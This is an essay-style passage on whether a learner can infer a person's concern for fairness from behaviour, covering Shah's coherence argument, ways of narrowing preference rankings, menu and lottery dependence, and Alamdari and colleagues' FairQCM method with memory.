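The agent gets 1 at every step. No step can be worth more than that, so no other behavior scores higher. (If some actions could prolong the sequence, the function would also have to give 0 at every step after the first departure from $\pi$, since an agent might otherwise depart once to collect more points later.)

Suppose A shares with B on Monday, steals from B on Tuesday and returns the money on Wednesday. The construction gives A a utility function for which this is the best possible week. It works equally well for someone who shares every day or follows an arbitrary rule. The construction is similar to the log-probability reward, which also reproduces behavior by copying it.

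Shah was responding to the argument that a highly intelligent machine must pursue goals because theorems about rational choice imply that it will maximize expected utility. One of his counterexamples is a robot that just twitches. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* explains, the robot perfectly maximizes a function that assigns 1 to whatever its twitching brings about and 0 to everything else, but it isn't trying to achieve anything. Preferences over whole histories can likewise represent any pattern of twitches, so the fact that they can also represent a concern for fairness is no evidence that a learner will find one.

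The problem for the reply takes the form of a dilemma:

1. To act on A's concerns about fairness and rights, a machine has to infer from behavior how A ranks histories.
2. The machine either considers every possible ranking or restricts the rankings in advance.
3. If it considers every ranking, A's behavior rules out no motive.
4. If it restricts the rankings, it can learn about fairness and rights only if the rankings that remain can express them.
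5. So A's behavior alone can't ensure that the machine learns about fairness and rights. That also depends on how someone restricted the rankings.

The third premise holds even though A's honesty seems to be evidence against selfishness. If we take a completely selfish person's ranking and move the one history that A actually lived to the top, the new ranking fits everything A has done and still orders all other histories selfishly. The same change works for the ranking of a spiteful person or a saint. A learner can dismiss the altered rankings as contrived, but doing so already restricts which rankings it allows.

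A defender of the reply will most likely accept the fourth premise and say that any sensible designer would include the right features. That may be true, but it concedes the main point, because the designer must then know in advance that permission or past favors might matter. Suppose A borrowed 20 dollars from B and pays it back. If the learner's only features are A's money and B's money, the repayment looks like a gift. Adding a feature for debts lets the learner consider the right explanation, but the learner still has to rule out the others.

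### How much one life leaves out

Suppose A decides 20 times in a year whether to share something with B or keep it. There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of actions, and a learner observes only one of them. To describe A's behavior completely, the learner would also need to know what A would do after every possible series of earlier choices. There are 1,048,575 such decision points, and A reaches only 20 of them. With 33 decisions, there would be about 8.6 billion possible sequences, more than the number of people alive.

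Restricting the preferences A might have makes the problem much smaller. If only the number of times A shares can matter, there are 21 kinds of history to rank instead of a million. If A follows the Fehr–Schmidt formula, the learner only has to estimate two numbers. But a learner that only counts how often A shares can't distinguish sharing in response to B's kindness from sharing equally often at random. Researchers have suggested several ways to narrow the possibilities without excluding motives such as reciprocity.

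### Five ways to narrow the possibilities

A learner could start by treating simpler rankings as more probable. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* makes a good case that this eliminates Shah's construction. A short program that prints "twitch" over and over would predict the twitching robot. A program that models the whole world, works out the consequences of each possible twitch and picks the one with a utility of 1 would be much longer and no more accurate. Shah's utility function also can't predict behavior in advance, because nobody can write it down until they know what the robot does.

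A preference for simplicity gives a reason to ignore contrived rankings, but choosing between motives that are all fairly simple is harder. "A respects B's property" and "A is afraid of getting caught" are both short explanations of why A leaves the till alone. Under a common rule, each extra bit in an explanation halves its starting probability, so an explanation that is 10 bits longer starts out 1,024 times less likely. But an explanation's length depends on the language someone chooses to write it in. A language with a basic word for "owner" would favor property, while one with a basic word for "penalty" would favor fear. Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror-image problem also remains.

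The learner could assume that a few features, such as A's share or B's permission, have the same weight in every situation. Each choice then provides evidence about all the others, and 20 choices may be enough to estimate two or three weights. Observing a single situation cannot show whether this assumption holds. It is often wrong for social motives, as Blanco and colleagues found when they tried to predict people's choices in one game from their choices in another.

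The learner also has to decide which situations are alike. Suppose A gives B the larger share on Monday and keeps the larger share on Tuesday. A is inconsistent if the two days count as the same situation, but is taking turns if Tuesday counts as different because B had the larger share the day before. With no limit on what can make situations different, nobody is ever inconsistent, and the learner can't use one choice to predict the next.

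Pooling data from many people can supply evidence about decision points that A never reaches, on the assumption that A resembles those people. A may never have worked at a till without a camera, but thousands of others have. If 70 percent of people who are honest on camera are also honest off camera, the learner can start with a 70 percent chance that A is too. That estimate may be good enough for a shop that hires hundreds of people, but a machine that serves only A can't use it to determine whether A is in the 70 percent or the 30 percent. Pooling also can't separate motives that nearly always occur together. If nearly every till has a camera, adding more people mostly adds more honest choices that fear of getting caught could explain.

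A machine can ask A what A would do at a decision point that A has never reached, such as whether A would cross B's lawn if B agreed but the grass was wet. Questions are efficient when the learner already has a list of possibilities, since ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions with reliable answers can pick one motive out of 1,000. They are impractical without such a list, because finding one ranking of 1,048,576 histories, allowing any order without ties, would take about 19.5 million yes-or-no questions.

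Asking A questions supplies comparisons that are missing from A's behavior, but the learner still needs information about how A's answers relate to A's motives. A may want to look good or may be wrong about what A would do. If A's answers conflict with A's behavior, the learner needs some further basis for favoring one over the other.

**Language models.** A learner that starts from a language model can already represent many motives, because people have written a great deal about why they kept a promise, resented an offer or returned money they could have kept. When A helps B move house, the learner can consider that A is repaying a favor, even if no programmer listed favors as a feature. This is probably the most useful of the five ways, because it widens the range of motives the learner can express while still making most contrived rankings unlikely.

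The additional knowledge comes from what other people have written, so the learner could wrongly assume that A has a typical motive. Writers also have reasons to describe their own motives generously. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit some values from the language models they are built on, so two learners might explain the same favor differently. A learner could check its guess by watching A in a situation where the candidate motives lead to different choices, but such a situation might not arise for a long time.

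### Does training remove odd preferences?

In the debate that followed Shah's post, some people argued that contrived preferences over histories are not a practical concern because training removes them. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps, a trader can collect three cents and leave the agent with the fruit it started with. One could say that the agent has lost nothing because it enjoys that exact sequence of trades, but a training process that grades agents on later results would still penalize it if it kept losing pennies. Natural selection puts similar pressure on animals. The agents that survive should mostly behave as if they had a consistent ranking of outcomes.

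Others answered that this argument assumes that training rewards outcomes, which Shah's critics would have to establish separately. One participant imagined a pretend stock market for teenagers who don't care about profits and only want the prices to show their favorite numbers. Such a market would be full of easy profits that nobody took. The reply was that those students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to whoever traded consistently.

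The argument from training is plausible for AI agents whose developers reward them for getting results. But as a defense of the whole-history reply, it rules out too many preferences. A person who keeps a promise at a loss, or refuses 2 dollars because the offer was insulting, also gives up a better result because they care how it comes about. Pressure that eliminated every such preference would eliminate much of fairness too. People evidently still have some of these preferences, since they refuse money in anonymous games they play only once. Some may have survived because a reputation for fairness is useful in the long run. But a learner built on the assumption that only useful preferences survive will tend to interpret A's fairness as a strategy, which is the interpretation that defenders of the reply wanted to avoid.

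### Options that nobody took

Even a complete record of events can leave out something that matters to fairness. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Sen argues that people's preferences may depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it. For example, A may be delighted when B hands over the largest slice of cake but would never take it uninvited.

A's choice can also depend on the other slices on the plate. Offered a large, a medium and a small slice, A politely takes the medium one. Offered only the medium and the small, A takes the small one. No ranking of slices fits both choices, because A would have to prefer medium to small and small to medium. Yet A is following a simple rule of never taking the largest slice. The same pattern violates Brown's dominance condition, and responders in the mini-ultimatum games were similarly sensitive to the menu.

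A's actions show only the slice A took, so a history must also record the menu unless its description of each state reveals every option. With the menu included, "medium when there was a larger one" and "medium when it was the largest" are different outcomes, and A can rank them consistently. But the number of outcomes grows quickly. With ten slices, each slice appears in 512 possible menus, so there are 5,120 combinations of slice and menu instead of 10 outcomes.

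The larger problem is that choices from different menus can no longer conflict. Every combination of slice and menu now appears in only one choice, so any behavior fits some ranking. To learn anything from one menu about another, the learner has to assume that only certain facts about the menu matter, such as whether a slice is the largest. People would readily agree on that assumption for cake, but for a wage offer they might disagree about whether it matters that the employer could have paid more.

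### A fair chance

Lotteries raise a related problem, which the economist Peter Diamond pointed out in 1967. In a later version by Mark Machina, a parent has one treat and two children and doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather flip a coin than simply give it to either of them. Expected utility theory can't represent this if the only outcomes are who gets the treat. If each outcome is worth 1, the coin flip is worth

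$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 = 1$$

which is no better than giving the treat to either child directly.

After the coin favors one child, the other might point out that the parent prefers flipping a coin to handing over the treat, and so should flip again. The parent will refuse because both children have had their chance. There is still one treat and two children who want it, so only the past is different from before the flip.

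A defender of the whole-history reply can answer that the flip is part of the history. If getting the treat after a fair flip is worth 1.2 and getting it without one is worth 1, the parent has a reason to flip once and no reason to flip again. This works, but the history must also include the younger child's chance of winning, which is a fact about what could have happened. Without that fact, a fair flip could not be distinguished from the flip of a coin with a 90 percent chance of favoring the older child if both gave the same child the treat.

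As with menus, this repair can go too far. If every outcome includes the lottery that led to it, no two lotteries have an outcome in common, and expected utility theory no longer rules out any ranking of lotteries. One could limit the repair to differences that people have good reason to care about. Whether each child had a fair chance seems to be such a difference, while the color of the coin does not. But deciding which differences qualify requires a judgment about what is reasonable, which can't be inferred from the parent's choices.

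A machine that learned only who received treats would infer that the parent doesn't mind which child gets one. To save time, it might always give the treat to whichever child is closer. Each treat would go to a child the parent was happy to give it to, but the other child would have had no chance of getting it.

### Fairness that needs a memory

Fairness can also depend on events long before the current choice. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of two countries that each receive 40,000 vaccines over four months. In one plan, one country gets every shipment in the first two months and the other gets every shipment after that. In another plan, each country gets 10,000 every month. The totals are equal, but under the first plan, people in the second country may fall ill before its shipments begin.

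To judge a history, their framework needs a measure of how well each person or country has done so far, a list of times to check it, and a rule for combining the results. The checks can happen only at the end, at regular intervals, after every step, or after a particular event, such as the delivery of another million doses. The table applies three standards to the two plans and to a third in which the countries take turns in a different order. "X" and "Y" stand for monthly shipments of 20,000 doses to the respective countries.

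| Shipments | Gap at the end | Average size of the monthly gap | Average lead of X, counting Y's leads as negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, X, Y, Y | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| X, Y, Y, X | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Half to each every month | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who looks only at the end would consider all three plans fair. Someone who thinks that X's early lead and Y's later lead cancel out would accept the second and third, and someone who objects to every gap would accept only the third. An official who always divides shipments equally satisfies all three standards, so this behavior doesn't reveal which one the official holds. If equal shipments became impractical, the official's choice among the other plans would reveal more.

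A machine with access only to the current state can't apply most of these standards. Alamdari and colleagues therefore add a memory to the state. They prove that a finite memory is enough when the measure of how people are doing has a finite number of possible values and a device with a fixed number of internal settings can work out its value by reading the history one step at a time. Remembering who got the last doughnut meets these conditions, but keeping an exact count of everyone's doughnuts doesn't if there is no limit on how long the process lasts.

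In practice most processes end, so a machine can keep a count, but this can require a great many states. In one simulation, a shop bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps, and a server gives it to one of five customers. The customers come and go, and a doughnut is wasted if the chosen customer isn't at the counter. Without a memory there are only 32 states, one for each combination of customers at the counter. There are about 97 million possible combinations of doughnut counts, so a memory that records every customer's count allows up to 3.1 billion states, most of which a learner will never see.

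Alamdari and colleagues reduce this burden by using each experience many times. When the server gives someone a doughnut, their program, FairQCM, also calculates how fair the same step would have been if the earlier counts had been different. FairQCM learned fairer policies than the alternatives they tested, both in the doughnut shop and in a simulated bank where the goal was to give two groups the same number of loans while making a profit. One alternative used a memory that recorded only how much more each customer had received than the customer who had received least. A neural network that learned what to remember did better than some of the hand-designed memories.

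*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* points out that discounting the past, as reward traces do, also keeps the memory bounded however long the process lasts. If a customer gets a doughnut at every step, a full count grows forever, but a count that loses a tenth of its value at each step never exceeds 10.

These methods help a machine act fairly when its designers have already decided what fairness is and what the machine should remember. FairQCM can calculate the fairness of steps that never happened only because it is given the formula for fairness. A learner trying to infer a person's idea of fairness would have to work out both the formula and what to remember from that person's behavior. Suppose A and B share a kitchen and both think they should wash the same number of dishes. A counts every dish since they moved in, while B starts again each month.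 On the first of March, A refuses to wash up because B is 12 dishes behind by A's count. A learner that restarts the count each month would interpret the refusal as shirking, while one that counts from the day they moved in would interpret it as insisting on an equal split.
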